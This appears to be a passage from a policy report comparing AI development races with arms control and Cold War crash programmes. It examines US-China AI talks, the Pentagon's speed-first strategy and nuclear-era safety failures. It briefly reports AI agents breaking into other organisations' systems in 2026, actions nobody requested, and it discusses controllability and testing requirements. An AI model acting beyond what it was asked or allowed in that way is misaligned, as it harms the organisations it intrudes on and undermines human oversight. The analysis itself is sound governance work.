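Governments might make the same choice with AI. They could agree to limit something visible, such as the size of data centres, while laboratories kept improving models in ways that are harder to observe. Even if the limit held for decades, it might add little time to correct mistakes.

The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole category of weapons but provided no way to check that states were complying. The Soviet Union was one of the states that took formal responsibility for the treaty, yet it expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, though US officials suspected the real cause. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the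 programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

That was 17 years after the convention came into force. In the illustrative calculation, restraint fails if detection takes more than 28 months. Biological weapons are hard to detect partly because the same equipment can make vaccines, and AI chips likewise have both civilian and military uses. Negotiators worked on inspections for the convention until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose American commercial secrets. AI companies could make the same objection.

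The INF Treaty is strong evidence that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. It banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors visited bases and watched the destruction. US inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray large containers leaving the plant, while Soviet inspectors monitored a factory in Utah.

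The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. US officials later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned missile in the late 2000s, but they did not publicly accuse it until 2014. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. If the US account is right, the violation began after the inspectors had gone and stayed out of public view for years. The case supports the view that quick detection matters, though relations between the two countries had also worsened, which could have led Russia to cheat even with inspectors present.

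New START shows that good verification does not guarantee restraint. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections worked, but they stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and the two governments then let them lapse for political reasons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

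In November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war "must never be fought" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). Bessent said there had also been discussion of how to contain the growth of nuclear weapons. The declaration repeats a principle US and Soviet leaders stated in 1985 and does not replace any of the limits or inspections that expired in February.

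These cases show that states can restrain themselves without an authority above them. They also suggest that a limit on the pace of AI would be unusually hard to check. Large data centres use enough electricity and produce enough heat for outsiders to find many of them, so governments could probably count them much as they counted missile sites. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a more capable model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need records of how the chips were used, and some assurance that no other chips were hidden. A limit on AI would also reduce companies' revenue, whereas the INF missiles had no commercial customers.

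### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The two governments have begun with promises that require little sacrifice. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). Neither government can easily check the other's command system, but the promise may not need much checking because neither has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. With a monthly gain from cheating of 0.1 instead of 3, restraint in the earlier example would hold even if detection took almost 20 years.

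The Trump administration started its own talks in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round. At a summit in Washington days later, the two countries formally established a continuing dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' texts. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text refers to AI.

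Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke in Washington about keeping AI under human control. Both statements are compatible with a communication channel for AI incidents, but Trump's gives little reason to expect a limit on development.

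The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could help developers correct mistakes if one country warned the other about a fault that both countries' models might share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that an agent breaking into foreign computer systems could meet that threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

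Under Chan's narrower test, the two countries might never have discussed most of the summer's break-ins, though these were the warnings that led OpenAI to redesign its safeguards. A lower threshold would give developers more to learn from but also reveal more about each country's weaknesses. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. By 17 November, neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

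On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This subject bears more directly on the time available to correct mistakes. Better tests could make each round of safety iteration more effective without either country slowing down. Neither would need to verify that the other used the advice, since a state that ignored it would mainly miss faults in its own models.

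Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision made with AI and to prevent AI from taking major military action by itself. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

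The broader promise is also more tempting to break. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. A commander who removes the human from an air defence system might gain a few decisive seconds, and the other side could not easily find out. That gain is much larger than either country could expect from automating a nuclear launch. It would also come during a war, when a threat to end cooperation later does little to deter.

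Reports conflict on what Trump wants next. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations on AI, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship could support. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept a limit.

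US and Chinese military officers met in Washington and Shanghai in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because US officials disagree about it. Ships and aircraft are easy to see, so this slow progress suggests that an agreement on what happens inside AI laboratories would take much longer.

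United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed another round of AI talks for 27 November. In the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Abiri proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared minimum standard for testing would protect some time to correct mistakes in both countries. It would also be easier to check than a limit on speed, because each side could examine the other's public models for faults that the required tests should have caught. Neither side could check models that the other's laboratories kept for their own use in this way.

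## How national-security framing changes the risk that is accepted

A shared testing standard helps only if governments refuse to use systems that fail the tests, and they may be less strict about this when they believe national security is at stake. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon that moving too slowly on AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Officials who think this way may stop testing early even when they have time to continue.

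### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

*Securitization* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach asks four questions about any such claim:

1. Who declares the threat?
2. What do they say is under threat?
3. Who has to accept the claim?
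4. Which exceptional measures follow?

The third question matters because a declaration can fail. If a minister calls something a threat to the nation's survival and nobody believes it, the normal rules stay in place. The theory also leaves open whether the threat is real, so officials who securitize a danger may be right about it.

Company executives, as well as government officials, have presented falling behind in AI as a threat to national security. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Both men said that American power or democracy was under threat.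 The people they had to persuade included the president, Congress, and the officials who decide when a system is ready for use.

Later scholars added that security measures can grow out of office routine, without any dramatic declaration. A purchasing rule or a monthly meeting can change how much risk an organisation accepts long after people have forgotten the speech that led to it.

### What the framing does to the calculation

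The formula that compared a firm with a state can also show how framing changes a single government's decision. *L* and *A* are again the costs of losing and of an accident, and *p* is the amount by which moving faster reduces the chance of losing. Moving faster is then worth *p* × *L*, while an extra accident probability of *r* costs *r* × *A*. The government will accept extra risk up to

*r* = *p* × *L* / *A*

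| What officials believe | *p* | *L* | *A* | Accepted extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing would be a setback | 10 points | 10 | 100 | 1% |
| Losing would threaten survival | 10 points | 80 | 100 | 8% |
| Losing would threaten survival, and speed matters twice as much | 20 points | 80 | 100 | 16% |
| Losing would threaten survival, and so would an accident | 10 points | 80 | 800 | 1% |

In the first two rows, the system is equally dangerous and the rival equally close. The accepted risk rises from 1% to 8% only because officials think losing would be worse.

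Accepting a higher risk can greatly reduce the time available for correction. Suppose a new system has a 16% chance of causing an accident, and each 15-day round of safety work halves that chance. Officials who accept a 1% risk will wait for four rounds, or 60 days, while officials who accept 8% will stop after one round, 45 days earlier.

These figures are invented, and there is no evidence that any government uses such a formula to make decisions. The formula helps show which beliefs to look for in what leaders say.

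President Trump's replies to calls for a slowdown are mostly about the danger of losing the AI race. He told AI leaders that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he refused to sign the May order because he did not want to get in the way of the US lead. Taken literally, his remark means that a country that loses the AI race loses everything else too, which would make *L* as large as it could be. Amodei and the employees who signed the open letter on pacing worried about what AI might do if development went too fast, so they argued mainly about *A*. Trump could accept their estimate of the harm from an accident and still reject a slowdown if he thought losing would be far worse.

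His remarks are an uncertain guide to his policy. He has been quoted both for and against regulating AI, and he signed a voluntary review in June after rejecting one in May. A president may also talk about winning to please voters or to pressure China.

### The Pentagon's January strategy

In a memorandum to the military dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that he expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He wants the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, to recognise that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

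The Department of War's official announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, links to the strategy and promises a "wartime approach" but does not repeat that sentence. In a speech reported in Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*, Hegseth contrasted America's "peacetime science fair" with its adversaries' "wartime arms race".

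Hegseth does not define alignment. In a strategy about AI models, the word most naturally means that a model behaves as its developers intend. If he meant this, he is willing to use models that sometimes do things nobody wanted. But the sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, not how models behave. People in large organisations also use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices, so Hegseth may have meant that staff should not wait for everyone to agree. That could also raise the accepted risk, if one of the offices that disagreed was responsible for testing.

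He ranks the two risks without estimating them on either reading. The ranking might be right for a program that summarises supply records and wrong for one that helps choose targets. The strategy covers both kinds of system. One of its seven leading projects gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and another develops agents for planning campaigns and carrying out attacks.

Hegseth also tells staff to approach "risk tradeoffs" as if "we were at war". During a war, soldiers may die because a useful system arrives late, so a commander can reasonably accept one with known faults. The United States was not at war with China, and in peacetime an extra month of testing usually does much less harm. Officials who follow the instruction will therefore overestimate the harm from delay unless a war is close.

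Two of the strategy's measures could directly reduce the time for correction. The first is a target to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth makes this a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that cannot meet it may lose contracts. The 30 days start after the developer finishes its own tests, so the target mainly limits the military's testing. At the illustrative 15 days per round, military testers would have time for two rounds on uses that the developer may never have tried.

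The Pentagon would also replace models quickly. If it switched each time a new model took the lead, it would use each one for about seven weeks, the median time a model keeps the lead. Its engineers would then have to look for faults in the next model.

The second measure is a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The board can therefore waive a test that exists only in Pentagon policy, but not one that Congress has written into statute. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including "test and evaluation and certification". He could mean obstacles that delay testing, but his list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation", which suggests that he sees some of the tests themselves as obstacles.

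The strategy has some safety advantages. Old models have faults too, and a military that can update its software quickly can also repair it quickly. Hegseth wants feedback from users within days and designs that let engineers replace one component at a time. However, users mostly discover faults by running into them. This is tolerable in office software, but a targeting system could kill someone before anyone reports the fault.

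The progress reports may also encourage managers to neglect faults. Hegseth asks for monthly figures on how quickly the leading projects deploy AI, and for measures of how much staff use it and how it affects their missions. He does not ask how many serious faults are found or repaired, so a manager who delays a project to fix one will look slow in the monthly report.

Hegseth describes the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", and his 30-day limit starts whenever a company releases a model. Commercial competition therefore sets much of the pace at which the Pentagon wants to move. If AI companies released models less often, the military would have more time to test each one, even if the rivalry with China stayed the same.

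### What the president's memorandum added

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, also calls for speed but requires testing. It covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies, and replaces a Biden administration memorandum.

| | Hegseth's strategy, January | Trump's memorandum, June |
|---|---|---|
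| Speed | Newest models in use within 30 days of public release | Most advanced models available "without delay" |
| Testing | "Blockers" to be eliminated | Rigorous testing; standard methods due within 120 days |
| Control over AI | "Imperfect alignment" accepted as the smaller risk | Systems must be "steerable, and controllable" |
| Exceptions | A board can waive requirements not set by law | Agencies can keep certain suppliers that break the policy for up to a year, and must report it |
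| Accountability | One leader for each main project | Commanders and agency heads answer for protecting civil liberties |

The memorandum defines *steerability* as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and *controllability* as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Together they are close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. Trump therefore requires something that Hegseth, on the most natural reading of his strategy, was prepared to do without. Trump also tells agencies to make their policies consistent with the memorandum, though he does not mention the sentence about imperfect alignment.

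Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing rapid adoption. That is fair relative to the Biden policy, but the memorandum is more cautious than Hegseth's strategy. The privacy group EPIC is more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

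The timetable gives some support to those who doubt the promises of caution. Agencies had the same 120 days, until 3 October, to write standard test methods and to change their purchasing rules so that they could adopt new models quickly. The memorandum does not require agencies to finish the test methods before they speed up purchases. It also sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum testing period, so an agency could test a model for two days and claim to have complied.

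The section on accountability requires commanders to make sure that AI is not used for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. It does not assign responsibility for an accident caused by a system deployed too early, although ordinary military discipline may cover this.

Another provision could slow repairs. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has good reason for this, because a model that suddenly changes during an operation could endanger lives. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to correct it. An agreed emergency procedure could reduce the delay.

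### Whether arms-race claims lower engineering standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that claims about an AI arms race are weakening safety standards that engineers developed during the Cold War. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power, thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate how likely an accident is and society should decide how much risk it will tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

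Engineers can turn such a limit into requirements for equipment. The strictest of four standard levels allows a safety system to fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows at most one failure in ten. Testers who know the required level can tell whether a fault is serious enough to delay the system.

Khlaaf and Myers West point out that no public body has set such limits for AI. They think AI laboratories and safety organisations have set their own instead, justifying them by reference to a race with China or to speculative catastrophes. They also accuse these groups of weakening established terms such as *safety case*. Engineers use a safety case to show that a system is safe enough for one particular use in a defined setting. AI developers have used the term for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without stating an acceptable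 probability.

General tests of AI have a similar weakness. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, while AI developers often test a model on a range of puzzles and other tasks. A high score does not show that the model can translate intercepted Arabic conversations well enough to help select targets. Khlaaf and Myers West cite reports that the Israeli military used AI translation in this way in Gaza, although such models were known to be inaccurate in Arabic.

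Their case for limits tied to a specific use is convincing. Hegseth's strategy, published later, has the problem they describe, because it ranks delay as worse than accidents without specifying how many accidents would be too many. Under a numerical limit, officials who wanted to deploy a failing system would have to change the limit openly or break it.

Their explanation of who lowers the standards fits the strategy less well. They mainly blame laboratories and safety organisations, but in January 2026 a member of the president's cabinet told the military to accept more risk. One laboratory, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon because it wanted to keep some limits. This suggests that a government can raise the accepted risk without AI companies persuading it to, though earlier lobbying may have influenced how officials saw the race.

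The comparison with the Cold War is also incomplete. Starr's proposed limit was for civilian nuclear power, so it is weak evidence of how much risk governments accepted in their weapons programmes. Because AI never had an agreed limit, Khlaaf and Myers West cannot measure how far standards have fallen. They show that AI developers use looser standards than some other industries, but not that talk of a race loosened those standards.

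They also dismiss the danger of AI acting on its own as speculative. That view was easier to defend before agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The case for testing each use separately still holds, but those incidents show that the tests should cover actions nobody asked the system to take.

Khlaaf and Myers West make another argument that should interest even officials who care only about winning. They think lower standards could put the United States at a disadvantage, because unreliable AI can fail in battle and gives adversaries more ways to attack. An accident would then also raise the chance of losing. Let *q* be the size of that increase. The limit on extra risk becomes

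*r* = *p* × *L* / (*A* + *q* × *L*)

Suppose that skipping further tests lowers the chance of losing to an enemy by 10 percentage points (*p*), and that leaders rate the harm of losing at 80 (*L*) and the harm of an accident at 100 (*A*). They would accept an accident risk of up to 8%. If an accident would also raise the chance of losing by 50 percentage points, they would accept only 5.7%. If they then feared losing ten times as much, they would accept 16%, compared with 80% if an accident had no effect on the chance of losing. The accepted risk could never exceed 20%, because a greater fear of losing would also make them more afraid of an accident that helped the enemy. A military that believes an accident would help the enemy has a reason to keep testing even when it takes the race very seriously.

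### Whether talk of China changes public opinion

In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Those who named China as the more advanced country outnumbered those who named the United States three to one, although many others were unsure and the leading US models were months ahead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI applications considered US leadership more important.

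To test whether the race with China changes what people will accept, researchers would have to show a message about it to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's answers with those of a group that did not see the message. No large experiment of this kind seems to have measured support for AI regulation or for faster development.

The closest evidence is a study of 2,000 US adults by GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance. The researchers planned their analysis in advance and randomly divided people into four groups. One group read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Two others read different warnings that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the last read no article. All four groups then said whether the country should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that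 meant giving up some advantages.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that a message about staying ahead had little effect. A warning that quoted Elon Musk reduced support for more military investment by 27%. A second warning, which quoted Stephen Hawking and appealed to common humanity, also had little effect.

This is only weak evidence that talk of China has no effect. All four groups, including the one that read no article, had first read that analysts believed a US-China arms race was beginning, so the experiment tested only the effect of a further message. Each group also had only about 500 people. If the answers had been yes or no, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points but could easily miss one of five. Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,600 people in each group.

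Ordinary polls show mixed results. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% supported developing AI weapons, but support rose to 53% if another country was developing them. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. Most chose stricter rules, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

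The results are compatible, since someone can want the army to match a foreign weapon and also want companies to test their products. But neither account describes a randomized comparison, so the polls cannot show how much mentioning a rival changed people's opinions. Respondents may also have answered the second Gallup question differently because they had just answered the first.

Research on other subjects suggests that such messages can work. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* reports an experiment in which messages about the threat from China changed people's foreign-policy preferences, whoever delivered them. The experiment did not cover AI, and people may react differently when competing raises the risk of an accident at home.

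Public opinion may matter less here than in most cases of securitization. Hegseth did not need voters' approval to create a board that waives Pentagon rules. Most of the people who had to accept his claim were officials under his command. Voters matter more to Congress, which can turn those rules into laws that the board cannot waive.

### When security concerns slow a release

Officials can also decide that AI itself is the threat to national security. In the fourth row of the earlier table, they fear losing just as much as in the second row, but they rate the harm from an accident at 800 instead of 100. The accepted risk falls back to 1%, and in the example they wait 45 days longer.

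Something like this happened when Mythos led officials to draft a pre-release review. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes that Trump signed the order creating the voluntary review on 2 June, three days before the memorandum telling the military to adopt AI faster. He treated AI as both a danger and a source of strength. The two policies can coexist because a government can keep a model from the public while its own agencies use it.

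Fear of helping a rival can also slow a release. Suppose publishing a model lets Chinese companies copy it, so that an early release reduces the chance of losing by only two percentage points instead of ten. With the other figures in the second row unchanged, the accepted risk falls from 8% to 1.6%. If early release would help the rival more than the United States, officials would have no competitive reason to accept any extra risk. The June directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline was also based on concern about foreign access.

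These delays do not always add time to correct mistakes. Officials who fear the AI itself have a reason to insist on repairs, but those who only want to keep a model away from foreigners may be satisfied once access is restricted, even if its faults remain. Secrecy can also keep out people who would have found those faults. A developer would gain more from the delay if officials let outside testers with security clearances examine the model while it was off the market.

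## What state crash programmes did to safety: the Manhattan Project and the Cold War

Hegseth tells Pentagon staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The US government worked that way on the atomic bomb from 1942 to 1945. The Manhattan Project was a *crash programme*, a state project that puts speed above cost and normal procedure. The Soviet Union ran its own crash programme, and both countries hurried new nuclear weapons into service for much of the Cold War.

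Commercial competition played almost no part in these programmes, so they show the effect of rivalry between states on safety largely in isolation. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state for a fee of one dollar. Governments left known faults in place for months or decades, but some of their engineers, under the same pressure, added margins and checks that later proved useful.

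### Plutonium experiments by hand

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, physicists had to find out how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction. They moved the metal and neutron-reflecting materials closer together until the reaction almost sustained itself. If they went slightly too far, a burst of radiation could kill anyone standing beside the assembly. Hugh Paxton writes in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a Los Alamos training course, that staff did this by hand because of "wartime urgency".

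On 21 August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was experimenting alone when he dropped a tungsten carbide brick onto the assembly around a plutonium sphere. He died 25 days later. Nine months after the accident, Louis Slotin used the same sphere to show a colleague how such experiments worked. The screwdriver he was using to hold up half of a beryllium shell slipped, and the shell closed. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* reports that a guard saw a blue light and felt intense heat. Slotin knocked the shell off almost at once but died nine days later.

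Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, reprints a witness's report. A colleague had asked Slotin for a demonstration on the spur of the moment. Slotin first said he lacked the materials, then remembered that there was plutonium in the building and said he would do it "in about two minutes". The witness replied that in that case he would leave, but he was joking, because everyone trusted Slotin's judgement.

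Daghlian's death had led managers to ban people from doing dangerous experiments alone. The ban did not make the experiment itself safer, and Slotin's accident exposed seven other people. After that accident, the laboratory finally suspended all assembly by hand until it had built a facility with remote control. It could have done so earlier, since in another series of experiments in 1945, observers had stood behind a concrete wall and released a piece of uranium by pulling a cord. Malenfant concludes that management was negligent, though he was judging the 1940s by the standards of a modern incident report.

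Wartime urgency better explains why the staff started working by hand than why they continued. Japan had announced its surrender a week before Daghlian's accident. Slotin died in peacetime, although the laboratory was preparing bombs for tests in the Pacific that summer. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) reports that the last such accident in the United States was in 1978, and credits formal standards, sturdier designs and shared lessons.

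### Care and haste at Hanford

The first large reactor at Hanford started up in September 1944. Within a day its power began to fall, and the chain reaction eventually stopped. The cause was xenon-135, a neutron-absorbing product of the reaction. Physicists had asked for 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers had insisted on 2,004, a third more, in case of unexpected problems. Some of the physicists had thought this a waste of time. Operators loaded the extra channels with fuel, which made up for the neutrons lost to the xenon. Without those channels, the project might have had to rebuild its reactors.

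Paxton describes a similar margin in the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel. Its designers had no experimental data on how much material could safely collect in one place, so they built in enough margin to run the plant cautiously until the data arrived. In both cases, the time engineers spent early on may have saved much more time later.

Hanford's managers took less care of the people who lived nearby. The federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the site released nearly 685,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine into the air from 1944 to 1947. During the war DuPont proposed a practice evacuation, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, refused because it would endanger secrecy.

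The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, and its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". Hanford let its fuel cool for longer, so that more of the iodine decayed, and installed scrubbers to clean the exhaust. By 1949 daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The US Air Force wanted to estimate Soviet plutonium production from the gases released during production, but it could not practise at Hanford because emissions there had become too low for aircraft instruments to detect from more than two miles away. Officials therefore planned a deliberate release, the *Green Run*. On 3 December, operators at Hanford dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, with the scrubbers switched off. About 8,000 curies of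 iodine-131 escaped.

Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so another 74 to 84 days of cooling would have halved it nine or ten times. The scrubbers would then have removed about 90% of what remained. On those figures, the same fuel would normally have released roughly one curie.

The weather was worse than planned, and the gas hung over the area for several days. Some plants had up to 400 times the level of radioactivity then considered safe for livestock over the long term. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet from Congress's auditors, reports that the release totalled almost 28,000 curies and exceeded local limits, though it was not considered unsafe at the time. ACHRE thought the effects on public health were quite limited. It was partly luck that they were, since nobody yet knew that people take in most of the iodine through milk.

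Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, wrote that month that his safety staff would resist a repeat. The people exposed did not learn of the Green Run until 1986, 37 years later. ACHRE accepts that its purpose had to be secret, but does not necessarily accept that the danger had to be. It also found little sign that the results were useful.

Officials had reasons for secrecy besides fear of the Soviet Union. Mark Goodman, who studied such releases for the committee, writes that the Atomic Energy Commission's insurance branch helped decide which documents to declassify, to protect the commission and its officials from lawsuits. A company might have the same motive, but the government could also use the secrecy laws.

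### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. If the bomb heated the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and fusion produced heat faster than the air lost it, the fire might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, checked the figures and concluded that this would not happen. A fuller report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), found that the air would lose heat faster than fusion produced it. Five bombs had exploded by then, but the report still called further work "highly desirable".

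This was good safety work done under intense pressure. It needed only a few physicists, who could do it while construction continued, and everyone who worked on the bomb would have died if their answer had been wrong.

The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 put other people at risk. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device the previous August, and the United States was hurrying to produce a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says the designers expected a yield of five to six megatons, but the device produced 15. They knew that the lithium-6, which made up 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel, would react, but they had not realised how much the rest would add.

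This mistake was probably not the main cause of the contamination that followed, although Brookings blames it. The planners had allowed for a yield of 15 megatons when they decided where to place their own people. A later seven-megaton device in the series produced a cloud almost as tall, so a bomb of the expected size would probably have contaminated the same islands.

The more serious mistake concerned fallout. Before a ten-megaton test in 1952, the task force moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Afterwards it could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. Many planners concluded that the rest had stayed in the upper atmosphere and that debris from later tests would too, but nobody had shown where it went. With money also short, they decided to try to avoid evacuations in 1954. In the Bravo test that year, large particles fell quickly from the top of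 the cloud and reached Rongelap, 110 miles away, within hours. The fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation.

The task force evacuated the islands a few days later and greatly enlarged the danger area, but it held the next test after only 26 days. The islanders lived under US administration but could not vote in US elections, and they had little power to stop the tests. The fallout also sickened all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Protests in Japan and elsewhere helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended US and Soviet tests in the air, so it took nine years to correct the fallout problem as a whole.

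### An explosion the Soviet government denied

The Soviet Union built Mayak, its first plutonium plant, in the Urals to end the US monopoly on the bomb. In its early years the plant poured radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. Later it kept the most dangerous waste in cooled underground tanks. One tank's cooling system failed and nobody repaired it. The waste dried out and heated up, and on 29 September 1957 it exploded, spreading about two million curies of radioactivity over a strip some 300 kilometres long.

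The authorities evacuated roughly 10,000 people, some of them after more than a year, without telling them the real reason. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, described the disaster in a British magazine, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. The Soviet government confirmed it in 1989, 32 years after the explosion.

Mayak's engineers knew what had happened and could improve their other tanks, but engineers in other countries who stored similar waste could not learn from the accident. The CIA had received reports of it within a few years but did not publish them. A government with nuclear plants of its own may prefer not to expose a rival's accident, because the news could alarm the public about those plants.

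### How long known hazards stayed in the arsenal

The US Strategic Air Command kept some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Three of its B-52s had accidents that became famous:

- In January 1961 one broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of its two bombs went through most of the steps that arm it. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.
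- In January 1966 another collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland.
- In January 1968 a third crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland with four bombs, which also scattered plutonium.

None of the bombs in the crashes at Palomares and Thule produced a nuclear explosion, partly because of earlier safety work. The conventional explosives in a bomb have to go off in a precise pattern to compress the plutonium, but a crash may set them off at a single point. Under the US rule of *one-point safety*, the chance that this causes a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million. Los Alamos had checked its designs in small secret experiments during a US pause in nuclear testing.

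The flights ended after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro. The crashes in Spain and Greenland embarrassed the United States in front of its allies, and Denmark, which governs Greenland, officially banned nuclear weapons from its territory. By 1968 the flights were also less necessary, because the United States had more missiles that could survive an attack.

It took much longer to improve the bombs themselves.

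| Safety measure | Clear warning | Start of the fix | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better electrical isolation, to keep stray current from setting off the bomb | Goldsboro, 1961 | First weapons in 1977 | About half of all weapons in 1990 |
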